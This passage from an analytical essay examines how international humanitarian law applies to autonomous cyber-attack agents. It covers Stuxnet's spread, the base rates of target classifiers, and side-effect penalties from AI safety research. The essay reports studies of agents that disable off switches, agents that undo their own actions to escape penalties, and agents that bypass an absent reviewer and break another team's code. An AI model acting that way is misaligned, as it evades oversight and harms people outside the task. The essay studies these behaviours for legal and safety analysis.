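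Stuxnet spread far more widely than its effects did. Symantec, a security company that monitored the malware's traffic, counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries by late September 2010 (*Stuxnet Dossier*, 2011). About 60% were in Iran, which leaves some 40,000 elsewhere. The count covered only machines that could contact the attackers' servers, so the true number was probably higher. From samples of the malware, Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

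In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Ralph Langner (2013), a specialist in industrial control systems, rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz. He found that the program never tried to reach random internet addresses and spread only between computers that shared a trusted network or exchanged files. But contractors who worked at Natanz also connected their laptops to other clients' networks, some of which had trusted links to other continents. Because Stuxnet sent the names and addresses of infected machines back to its makers, Langner infers that they expected the spread, accepted it and followed it closely.

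Stuxnet thus had a precise limit on its effects, which largely held, and a vague limit on its spread, which kept it within trusted connections but not within any one plant or country. A trigger controls what software does on the machines it reaches, but a limit on spread is needed to control which machines those are. Stuxnet's limit on spread was vague because nobody can list in advance every machine that a network trusts.

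The expiry date also limited Stuxnet's spread, since the program would infect no new machines after 24 June 2012. It contained nothing that could switch off the code already on an infected controller, according to Langner, and its makers could not call the attack off. They lost what online control they had in August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to their servers, and for the next 22 months the program ran on its own. Article 57 requires the ability to cancel an unlawful attack, and an expiry date is a poor substitute for that.

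Some lawyers nevertheless think Stuxnet would have met the rules. Opinio Juris' *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (2011), a post on an international-law blog, concedes that infecting industrial systems around the world appears indiscriminate, but says that Stuxnet did not seem to affect those systems as it did the ones in Iran, and that its designers had apparently taken care to confine the harm to their target. Article 51 of the Protocol offers some support for this view, since it bans methods whose *effects* the attacker cannot limit. An infected computer that still works normally has lost no function, so it would probably not count as damaged even under the wider views of damage that France and Costa Rica hold.

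That conclusion assumes that Natanz was a military objective and that the operation was part of a recognised armed conflict. Whether a plant that enriches uranium in peacetime is a military objective is open to dispute. The operation was not part of a recognised armed conflict, so its record shows only how Stuxnet's limits would have fared in one.

### Finding military machines among civilian ones

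Stuxnet's makers could describe their target almost exactly. An agent that has to find its own targets needs a classifier, a program that sorts machines into military and civilian based on what it can observe. When military machines are rare, even a very accurate classifier is wrong about many of the machines it labels military.

In a network of 10,000 machines, 20 of them military, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on each class would flag as military about 20 military machines (99% of 20) and about 100 civilian ones (1% of 9,980). About five in six flagged machines would therefore be civilian. This happens even when the classifier works as specified, because civilian machines outnumber military ones 499 to 1.

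| Search | Military machines flagged | Civilian machines flagged | Civilian share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machines, 99% accuracy | 19.8 | 99.8 | 83% |
| 10,000 machines, 95% accuracy | 19.0 | 499.0 | 96% |
| 10,000 machines, two independent checks at 99% | 19.6 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 100 machines including all 20 military ones, 99% accuracy | 19.8 | 0.8 | 4% |

The 95% row matters because an enemy disguises its systems, so a classifier that scores 99% in testing may do worse in a war. Adding a second check makes the result much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first check's. The gain is smaller with two classifiers that use the same traffic data, because they will often make the same mistakes. A report from a human source about what a building's computers do would be more independent.

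The last row uses the same classifier as the first, but planners have already confined the agent to a part of the network where a fifth of the machines are military. A reach limit therefore keeps software away from places it should not go and also makes the classifier's results more trustworthy inside the permitted area.

The rule on doubt gives no threshold for judging these numbers. Blank stresses in *The Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that the law requires reasonable, good-faith judgement based on the information available at the time, not certainty. In Stanislav Galić's case, for example, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required prosecutors to prove that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. This standard allows for honest mistakes, but it would hardly excuse an attacker who knew that five out of six flagged machines were civilian and attacked all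 of them.

In the first row, a flag justifies only further investigation. The program should treat the machine as civilian until the attacker has verified the target. The presumption in Article 52 does not strictly cover every kind of object, but it is the sensible starting point when 99.8% of a network's machines are civilian. The last two rows are harder to judge. If every flagged machine there were attacked, about one attack in 20 or 25 would still hit a civilian object, and lawyers could disagree about whether that leaves too much doubt.

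Verification may also fail for practical reasons, such as when a system programmed to consult a person about doubtful machines loses its connection. Blank argues that losing a technical capability changes what is feasible but does not remove the duty to verify. Software that cannot reach anyone should therefore hold back unless it has other good evidence. Designers who let it treat a lack of reply as approval have reversed the presumption.

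### The digital emblem

Hospitals and ambulances display the red cross, red crescent or red crystal to show that they are protected. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, an electronic mark that would do the same for medical and humanitarian systems on a network. Software could check for the mark before acting and rule out any action against a machine that carries it.

The current prototype, the Authenticated Digital Emblem, is hard to imitate because it relies on certificates, which are electronic documents whose issuer a computer can verify. Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) reports that it was tested at an exercise run by the CCDCOE. In July 2026 the ICRC began preparing it for operational use. Swiss broadcaster La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that the technical university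 ETH Zurich helped build the prototype, which still had to go through testing, standardisation and validation. In the same report, Pierre Krähenbühl, the ICRC's director-general, said that no recognised digital emblem yet existed. It is also undecided who would certify that an organisation is humanitarian and how authorities would authenticate the mark.

The emblem has since attracted diplomatic interest. ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that it was presented in November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, which selected it as an outstanding case of cooperation in cyberspace. The selection is a sign of goodwill, but it does not commit any army to program its software to respect the emblem.

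Even a universally recognised emblem would protect only a small group of systems. Burkhalter (2026), in *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, describes it as a means of protecting humanitarian and health organisations. Banks, schools and water companies would not carry it, although most of them are civilian objects too. If 50 of the 9,980 civilian machines in the example carried the emblem, the expected number of wrongly flagged machines would fall only from 99.8 to 99.3. The emblem is still worth adopting, because a machine it protects could be running an intensive-care unit. But software must not treat the lack of an emblem as evidence that a machine is military.

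### Civilians who direct AI agents

Classifying people is harder still, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and many now take some part through computers. In February 2022, the Ukrainian government called for volunteers to join the IT Army of Ukraine, which had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Its organisers gave them Russian targets to attack online.

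The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against another. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) examines the causation condition. Under the guidance, an act causes harm directly if the harm follows in one causal step, or if the act is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation. A radio operator who relays orders for a drone strike meets this condition as an integral part of the operation. Someone who finances or manufactures the drone is not participating directly, even if the strike could not happen without them.

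A volunteer who uses a language model to help write an attack program and then launches it by hand meets the test. So does one who approves each step that an AI agent proposes. But suppose a volunteer tells a group of agents to disrupt a military logistics company's network and then walks away, leaving the agents to decide over the following hours or days which machines to attack and how. Saito and colleagues argue that the harm is now many steps from the volunteer's act, and that no team of people is running an operation the act could be part of. The guidance would therefore treat the volunteer like a weapons manufacturer, as an indirect participant who keeps protection from attack. Saito and colleagues think this result goes against the purpose of the rule.

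It is debatable whether the guidance supports that conclusion. Under the guidance, laying a mine is direct participation, however long before the mine explodes, and launching agents against a named military supplier seems closer to laying a mine than to working in a munitions factory. Saito and colleagues answer that the person who lays a mine decides in advance what will set it off, whereas the agents make their decisions after launch, but a state under attack may not find that difference persuasive.

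Whichever view is right, an autonomous cyber system will struggle to apply it. Saito and colleagues argue that the volunteer's status depends on how much of the operation they specified at the start, and they grade this on five levels, from every step to only the goal. That information is in the instructions the volunteer typed, often on their own computer, where no outside company keeps a log. The network under attack receives only traffic, which may look the same whether the volunteer approved every action or none. The time limit is also hard to apply. If a civilian is a target only while participating, it is unclear whether participation ends when they launch the agents or when the agents stop.

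Under Article 52, an object's use can make it a military objective, so the volunteer's laptop may be one while it is attacking an army's network, even if the volunteer is a protected civilian. A system that can only disable the laptop therefore does not have to decide whether the volunteer is a lawful target, though it must still consider any harm to them. A system that also nominates people for others to strike would have to decide whether each person is a lawful target, and Article 50 requires it to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

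### Whether the software itself must be able to distinguish

Distinction binds the people who attack. They must aim at a military objective with a weapon they can direct at it, and they must know the weapon's weaknesses well enough to judge where they may use it. Critics of autonomous weapons, including Human Rights Watch, object that such weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Nathan Wood, a military ethics researcher in Hamburg, replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that these critics demand more than the law does, because a bomb cannot distinguish anything and no one calls all bombs unlawful for that reason.

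Wood's main example is a command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. The attackers can bomb it, which would kill everyone, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, so they expect it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood rejects the objection that the drone breaches distinction because it singles those people out, whereas the bomb only kills them incidentally. He argues that in both cases the attackers have directed a weapon at the command centre, and the drone only carries out a process they started. On his view, if proportionality permits the bomb, it also permits the drone, and the duty to minimise civilian harm requires the attackers to use the drone.

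Part of this argument applies easily to cyber systems. Software with a narrow trigger can be lawful even if it cannot recognise civilians, as the legal case for Stuxnet suggests. Requiring every program to recognise civilian objects would rule out simple tools that might do less harm than a missile.

Wood's examples depend on features that networks often lack, though. He notes that tanks and warships are fairly easy to recognise and that soldiers in wars between states usually wear uniforms. A military server may be the same commercial model as a school's and sit in the same data centre. Wood also describes conflicts in which fighters look like everyone else, and these are a closer comparison. He accepts that attackers in such conflicts must often hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act. Software would similarly have to wait until a machine did something military, such as relaying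 an army's orders. This would be slower and require far more observation than recognising a target by its appearance.

The drone's mistakes are also limited because it operates inside one building that is itself a military objective. If an agent on the 10,000-machine network may disable whatever it flags, the hundred civilian machines it hits are not inside any target, and the agent has selected each one as a separate object. The attackers could hardly call the whole network their military objective when 99.8% of its machines are civilian. Article 51 forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and it also bans bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. The second ban concerns bombardment, but its reasoning also applies to software that treats a country's network as a single target.

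Wood would probably agree that this use is unlawful, because he holds that a weapon's limitations restrict where people may deploy it. He also warns that an autonomous weapon without limits in time and place could endanger large areas. His test is whether those who launch the weapon can predict what it will do well enough for the mission. If they confine an agent to the 100 machines in the last row of the table, they can expect it to flag about one civilian machine. On the full network, they can expect it to flag about a hundred. If the agent can also follow trusted connections into other networks, as Stuxnet did, they cannot make an estimate because they do not know how many machines it will reach.

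## How do side-effect penalties work, and would they track civilian harm?

Reach limits and approved lists control which machines an agent acts on, but they do little to prevent harm that spreads from a permitted machine to the people who depend on it. For example, an agent might disable a router that is a lawful target and cut off a hospital that connects through it. Proportionality and the duty to choose the least harmful means both concern such harm, so an agent needs a way to measure it in order to respect them.

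Designers could list every harmful effect and attach a penalty to each, but they would miss some, just as they would miss some of the machines in an enemy's network. Researchers in AI safety have therefore looked for a general penalty that covers changes to the world without anyone naming them in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that should remove a computer virus without needlessly deleting files. Most proposals share one form:

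score = reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and λ is the penalty weight.

In this formula, only the size of the reward separates a task's purpose from its side effects. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that could walk around a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the benefit of saving a few seconds, while the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs. The penalty also applies to wiping a military server, even though that damage is the purpose of the task.

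### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' own penalty charges the agent for closing off possible futures. A state of the world is reachable if some series of the agent's actions leads to it. (This has nothing to do with a reach limit, which bars software from certain machines. An agent can obey every reach limit and still close off many futures, for example by wiping the one server it is allowed to touch.)

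Write ρ(x, s) for the reachability of state s from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, where γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all N possible states:

d = (1/N) Σ max(ρ(b, s) − ρ(c, s), 0)

In this formula, b is the baseline state and c is the current state. Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses count.

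An older measure penalized the agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline, so once it had broken one vase, breaking another ninety-nine added no penalty. Relative reachability does penalize the extra damage, but by less each time. In a network of three independent machines, each either working or permanently wiped, the agent can initially reach all eight possible states. Wiping one machine puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Wiping the second raises the penalty to 0.75, and wiping the third raises it to 0.875. In general, wiping k machines gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the tenth adds less than 0.001.

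The law has no such discount for quantity, so harm to the tenth clinic counts as much as harm to the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value more, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Suitable weights could correct the problem, but someone would have to decide which states matter.

The choice of γ also affects which legal view of damage the penalty reflects. If γ is 1, a state counts as fully reachable however long it takes to get there, so the penalty covers only irreversible changes. A week-long hospital outage that the agent could end would incur no penalty. This is close to the view that only a permanent loss of function is damage. A country that shares France's or Costa Rica's wider view would need a γ below 1, and the penalty for an outage would then depend on how many steps the agent needs to end it.

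### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue, and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

score(a) = reward(a) − λ × penalty(a)

Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could still achieve goal i if it took action a now and then did its best on that goal. The original version also divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(nothing) terms, so that λ has roughly the same effect in different situations. If each of ten machines has its own auxiliary goal worth 1, wiping all ten adds 10 to the penalty, and the tenth adds as much as the first.

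The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a factory's equipment makes almost any goal there harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve random goals will probably also preserve its ability to achieve the one its designers forgot to specify. Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals by default and found that five were enough.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized as much for gains in what it can achieve as for losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its own off switch can achieve more of everything, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The same rule would penalize software operating in foreign networks for taking control of a civilian network, even without damaging it, because control increases what the software can do.

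### Choosing the baseline

A penalty also needs a baseline. Researchers learned how much the choice of baseline matters by testing agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares.

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. The agent has to reach a goal square and can leave the dish alone without losing any reward. With no side-effect penalty, it scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. With a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state, it scored 0 because it took the dish off the belt. If the diner had eaten the sushi, the starting state would have become permanently unreachable and the agent would have been penalised. In a real network, civilians replace servers and delete old files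 all the time, so an agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop them.

Measuring side effects against what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a change from the baseline, and the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed whole.

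An attacking agent could have the same incentive to undo its own attack. Suppose it earns 10 points for disabling a missile-control server and loses 0.4 points for every step the server stays down. It would lose 8 points and keep 2 if the server stayed down for 20 steps, but it would keep 9.6 if it restored the server after one step.

Turner and colleagues' answer was the stepwise baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives the penalty once, when it acts, and gains nothing by reversing the result. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline passed the vase test.

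Some effects ought to be reversed, though. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. Similarly, an agent that has cut a civilian link on its way to a target should reconnect it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has already been penalized for the outage, and ending it early does not reduce that penalty. If gains count as much as losses, reconnecting the link is penalized as heavily as cutting it was, because it changes what is attainable by the same amount. This is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care to spare civilians. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline allows desirable undoing while preventing undesirable undoing.

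Side-effect penalties also need an extra calculation to count delayed harm. When an agent cuts a hospital's power, the generators start and nothing changes for the patients at first. To penalize later harm, the agent has to simulate two futures, one in which it acts and then stops, and one in which it does nothing. Turner and colleagues compared the two at a single later time step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses delayed effects beyond that step, so they add up the differences over the whole future. Either penalty is only as accurate as the simulation, which would have to include the generators and their fuel.

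Doing nothing can itself be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if an agent had taken over a power station's controls and letting go would black out the district, it would not be penalized for an action that caused the same blackout.

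### Early test results

In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five gridworlds. An agent passed if it finished its task without causing the side effect, except in the off-switch world, where it passed if it let itself be switched off.

| Test world | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | Pushing it into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
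| Pedestrian | Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Off switch | Disabling the switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase on a belt | Putting the rescued vase back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Moving pallet | Stopping it on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The comparison slightly favors the newer method, because relative reachability used the older inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their design choices. Their successful agent had a perfect model of each world, which nobody will have of an enemy's network. A version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test.

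Exact relative reachability is also hard to scale because it needs a value for every pair of states. If each machine is simply on or off, a 13-machine network has 8,192 states and about 67 million pairs, while a 50-machine network has about a quadrillion states. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned function for each auxiliary goal.

That made it possible to try the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it with a single auxiliary goal that the system had generated for itself. Side effects were measured as damage to green cells, which did not affect the agent's reward. In one building task, the penalised agent did 39% as much damage as an agent with no penalty and earned 11% more reward. In another, it did 63% as much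 damage and earned less reward than the agent with no penalty.

The fourth task is most like an attack, because the agent had to destroy red cells while sparing green ones. The penalty reduced the damage by only a quarter. One task in a game is weak evidence, but the result fits the problem with the eggs. When the task itself is destructive, a general penalty applies to both intended and unintended damage. A cruder penalty on any cell that differed from its starting value protected the green cells much better in this task, but the agent earned less reward.

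### Whose options the penalty protects

Both methods measure what the agent could still do, whereas the law protects civilians. Losses to the agent and to civilians often coincide, since neither can use a wrecked machine, but an action can also harm civilians without reducing the agent's options at all. For example, an agent might encrypt a bank's records and keep the key. The bank could not make payments, but the agent could restore the records at any time. The original state would therefore stay reachable, and relative reachability with γ at 1 would give a penalty of zero.

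Designers could instead define the auxiliary goals from the civilians' side, for example by asking how well the bank's staff could do their work if the agent stopped now. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli mention an earlier method that preserves value for another agent in the same environment. Using this approach for the bank would require a model of what its staff are trying to do and what they can repair without help. The designers would also first have to decide that the staff's goals mattered.

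### A router shared by a server and a hospital

An invented case shows what happens without such a decision. One router connects both a military server and a hospital. In this case, the router and the server are lawful targets, and cutting the hospital's link would count as civilian harm. The agent's three auxiliary goals are to keep the server, the hospital link and the router working. If the agent does nothing, the attainable value of each goal is 1.

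Action A shuts the router down for a while. It earns a reward of 10, and each of the three values falls to 0.8, so the penalty is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. Action B wipes the server and leaves the rest alone. It earns 9, the server's value falls to 0, and the penalty is 1.0. The scores are:

A: 10 − 0.6λ

B: 9 − λ

Nothing: 0

A starts higher and falls more slowly, so it beats B at every λ. Once λ passes 16.7, A's score drops below zero and the agent does nothing. At no λ does it choose B, although B is the only attack that spares the hospital. (Dividing the penalty by 3, as the original formula would here, triples the λ at which the agent gives up but changes nothing else.)

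Now suppose only the hospital link counts. A scores 10 − 0.2λ and B scores 9 whatever λ is, so B scores higher than A once λ exceeds 5.

| λ | A, everything counted | B, everything counted | Choice | A, hospital only | B, hospital only | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | A | 10 | 9 | A |
| 3 | 8.2 | 6 | A | 9.4 | 9 | A |
| 10 | 4 | −1 | A | 8 | 9 | B |
| 20 | −2 | −11 | Nothing | 6 | 9 | B |

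The general penalty fails because it treats the loss of a military server as a loss to avoid. It favours brief disruption of many things over lasting damage to one, and here the brief disruption reaches the hospital. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the total mass of its waste. The controller may pick a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces plenty of harmless oxygen. Raising λ eventually shuts the plant down, but no value of λ makes the controller choose the reaction that produces oxygen.

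Cautious tuning does not help either. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which should reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not careful enough. In the router case, the first useful thing the agent does is shut off the hospital. Lindner and colleagues warn more generally that tuning in fixed steps can jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely. If the penalty counts only effects on the hospital, the same procedure works well, because B incurs no penalty even at a very high λ and the agent chooses it from the start.

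The label on the server matters as much as the one on the hospital. Suppose designers give the hospital link a weight of 1, the router 0 and the server some weight u, perhaps out of a general preference for less destruction. B then beats A only if λ(0.2 − 0.8u) is greater than 1. If u is 0.1, λ has to exceed 8.3. If u is 0.25 or more, no λ is high enough, so a modest penalty for damaging the target brings back the original problem.

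So the penalty follows the law only after someone has labelled what is civilian and set λ, which means judging how much military advantage to give up to protect the hospital. With λ at 3, even an agent with perfect labels shuts down the router.

### Missing and uncertain labels

A recent experiment measured how often language-model agents cause harm that nobody has labelled for them. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository, where a reviewer had to approve any change to another agent's files. When the reviewer was unavailable, the agents began to do each other favours, some of which broke software belonging to an absent team. By default, the agents did not know about this harm, and it did not affect their rewards. On tasks where a favour could cause such harm, 43.7% of the completed favours did,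 although there was a safe way to make each of those changes.

The absent team is in roughly the same position as civilians in an enemy's network, because the agents' work affects it but it has no say in that work. The duty to choose the least harmful means would require the safe way whenever it was feasible and gave a similar advantage, but an agent whose reward leaves out the harm has no incentive to look for a safe way. Choudhury and colleagues point out that feedback about harm may steer agents towards safer choices but cannot guarantee them, because it can miss some effects and does not block the action. A penalty on labelled harm has the same two weaknesses. The figure comes from ordinary programming tasks, so it may not hold for attacks.

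Labels can also be uncertain. If the agent's data give a 50% chance that the link belongs to a hospital, a designer might halve the penalty. A then scores 10 − 0.1λ, and B scores higher only when λ exceeds 10 instead of 5. At a λ of 8, the doubt alone would lead the agent to shut the router. The law's presumption about objects such as hospitals favors protection when there is doubt, so the link should keep its full weight until there is good evidence against protecting it.

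In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the designers of a sufficiently capable agent would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make the goal safe. The theorem concerns extremely capable agents in complex environments, and they also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results. For a cyber system, this is a reason to combine penalties with limits on reach, because planners might manage to label everything that depends on 100 mapped machines but could not do so for a whole country.

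### Disruption costs in cyber-defence training

Software that trains agents to defend networks already penalises them for disrupting services. The best-known example is CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source simulator for training agents to attack or defend a network. It is the basis for the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions in autonomous defence. The 13-computer network described earlier comes from the second challenge.

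*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the penalties in that challenge. The defender loses 0.1 points for each turn that an intruder holds a user's computer, 1 for a server and 10 if the intruder disrupts the critical operational server. The defender also loses 1 point for restoring a computer, which represents the disruption to its users. This penalty is the same no matter who the users are or what they are doing.

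The fourth challenge, dated February 2024 in its documentation, *CAGE Challenge 4* (2024), has a more realistic penalty because the simulation includes users. Simulated staff try to do their work, and Castro and colleagues note that they occasionally let an intruder in by falling for a fraudulent message. According to *CAGE Challenge 4*, the defenders lose points whenever a member of staff cannot reach a service or use a computer, including when the defenders have taken it offline to restore it. The penalty is higher in parts of the network that are critical to a mission while that mission is active.

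This comes much closer to measuring civilian harm than reachability does, because it counts people who cannot do what they need to do. It also requires no theory of side effects. A designer could add a simulated hospital and penalize the system for every nurse who cannot open a patient's file. But the existing weights reflect the defender's military mission, and on an enemy's network the same scheme would need weights that reflect harm to civilians. The designer would also need to know who uses that network and for what. Attackers often lack this information, which defenders have about their own networks.

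Even the simple version has proved hard to implement correctly. *CybORG++* (2024), an improved version of the simulator, lists bugs in the second challenge, which many researchers had already used. Some of the defender's actions did not work as intended, and only certain kinds of intrusion reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised computer. An equivalent bug in a penalty for civilian harm would leave some kinds of harm unpenalized, and an agent would tend to find them during training.

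The sizes of the penalties are also somewhat arbitrary. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) criticises hand-set rewards for equating things that nobody has compared. In the second challenge, restoring one computer carries the same penalty as leaving an intruder on a user's machine for ten turns. Bates and colleagues trained agents on much simpler rewards, such as one point for each turn in which no machine was compromised. These agents defended better, and they used actions the original reward penalised, such as restoring machines, sparingly even though the simpler rewards had no penalty for them.

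A defending agent probably learns restraint because a needless action wastes a turn it could have used against the intruder, so defending well also keeps disruption low. An attacking agent usually loses nothing by cutting off a hospital along with a military server, and may save time. Unless the reward penalises civilian harm, training gives the attacking agent no reason to avoid it.

Researchers have also tried a disruption penalty on real military equipment. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to protect an unmanned ground vehicle of a type used in Ukraine. The agent earned points while the vehicle was driving and lost 10 whenever it interfered with the vehicle's systems unnecessarily. After training in simulation, the agent worked on the real vehicle, though the ride was jerky.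 The larger of their two experiments had six components and one goal, arriving on time. Madsen and colleagues still expected that mission-critical assets would be hard to represent in the reward once several components mattered in different ways, and they doubted whether anyone could model such cases reasonably at all. They had full access to the vehicle, whereas an attacker trying to represent a foreign city's hospitals, pumps and payment systems would have much less information.

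### Adjusting λ automatically

Since a good λ is hard to find in advance, a system could adjust it while it operates. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with a simple rule:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

After each action, ℓ is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 otherwise. The target α is the share of actions that the operator will accept being violations, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a clean action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 clean actions to cancel one violation, so λ settles where about one action in 20 is a violation.

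Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of violations ends up at or below the target even if the agent meets the most unfavourable situations possible. Their experimental results roughly match this. On 300 programming tasks in which an agent sometimes planted a security flaw, targets of 1%, 5% and 20% produced violation rates of 1.3%, 5.0% and 17.0%, compared with 55% without the penalty. In a text-based game with ethical choices, a 5% target produced a rate of 6.2% over 100 steps, because the rule had not had time to settle.

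The router case illustrates the effect of such a target. Assume that only the hospital link counts, that λ starts at 0, and that every shutdown of the router is a violation, because wiping the server would have achieved nearly as much without harming the hospital. If the same choice keeps recurring, the agent shuts down the router 18 times in a row before λ passes 5 and it switches to wiping the server. After nine clean operations, λ has fallen to 4.995, and the agent shuts down the router once more. From then on, it does so in every twentieth operation. The software is not malfunctioning, because the target allows violations at this rate.

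Whether the law permits a non-zero target depends on what counts as a violation. If ℓ records deliberate attacks on civilian objects, the target has to be zero, because distinction does not permit even a small percentage of them. (The same objection applies to the cost limit in constrained training.) Proportionality also applies to each attack separately, so 19 lawful attacks do not excuse an excessive one. A commander who set α at 5% for unlawful attacks would be approving them in advance.

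The answer changes if ℓ records honest mistakes that happen despite all feasible precautions, since these do not in themselves breach the law. A state could reasonably set a ceiling on them and make its software more cautious as the rate approaches that ceiling. But Overman and Bayati's rule also relaxes after a run of actions without mistakes, which is hard to defend when greater caution was feasible. It would be safer to let λ rise automatically and allow only a person to lower it. The rule seems best suited to disruption that is regrettable but lawful, such as brief interruptions to civilian internet access.

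Setting α to zero does not prevent violations either. The rule would never lower λ, but it would still raise λ only after harm occurs. In the router case, the agent would shut off the hospital 17 times before it stopped for good. Designers could run these trials in a simulator if they have one that includes the hospital.

The rule also needs someone to report each violation. Overman and Bayati show that it tolerates delayed reports and random errors, but they acknowledge that reliable reports are rare in many real settings. In an enemy's network, the errors would mostly be missed violations, because an attacker will often fail to notice harm and will seldom report harm that didn't happen. Each missed violation is recorded as a harmless action and lowers λ. If the attacker detects one violation in five, a recorded rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 25%.

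Overman and Bayati's proof also assumes that the baseline action never causes a violation. That is more plausible for an attacker than for a defender, since the law of armed conflict rarely obliges anyone to attack. But if an attack already under way turns out to be unlawful, Article 57 requires the attacker to stop it, so doing nothing may be the breach. Overman and Bayati add that a long-run rate is a poor tool for extremely rare catastrophes. No single action can count for more than 1, so a blackout across a whole region would raise λ by no more than the loss of one clinic's connection would.

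## Can proportionality be written as a number?

Proportionality compares the expected civilian harm (H) with the anticipated military advantage (M), and Chatham House (2018), a London policy institute, calls the essence of the rule uncontroversial. A program would need figures for both, and an exact point at which H becomes excessive. The simplest encoding would be:

an attack is unlawful if H > k × M

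Here k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. A few clear cases do little to narrow down its value. Among the invented options described earlier, option B was excessive, with a harm of 9 for an advantage of 2, while option C was not, with a harm of 3 for an advantage of 10. Any k from 0.3 to just under 4.5 is consistent with both judgments, and a k at the top of that range permits about fifteen times as much harm as one at the bottom for the same advantage.

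Armed forces have well-developed methods for estimating H. They have nothing comparable for M, and no agreed value of k.

### Estimating harm and deciding who approves a strike

Armies call incidental civilian harm collateral damage. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) describes collateral damage estimation, the usual way of predicting it. Analysts combine empirical data, past observations and computer models at up to five levels of assessment, then give the commander an estimate of how many civilians an attack may kill or injure. One American program estimates how many non-combatants are in an area and can infer what kind of people they are from the vehicles present.

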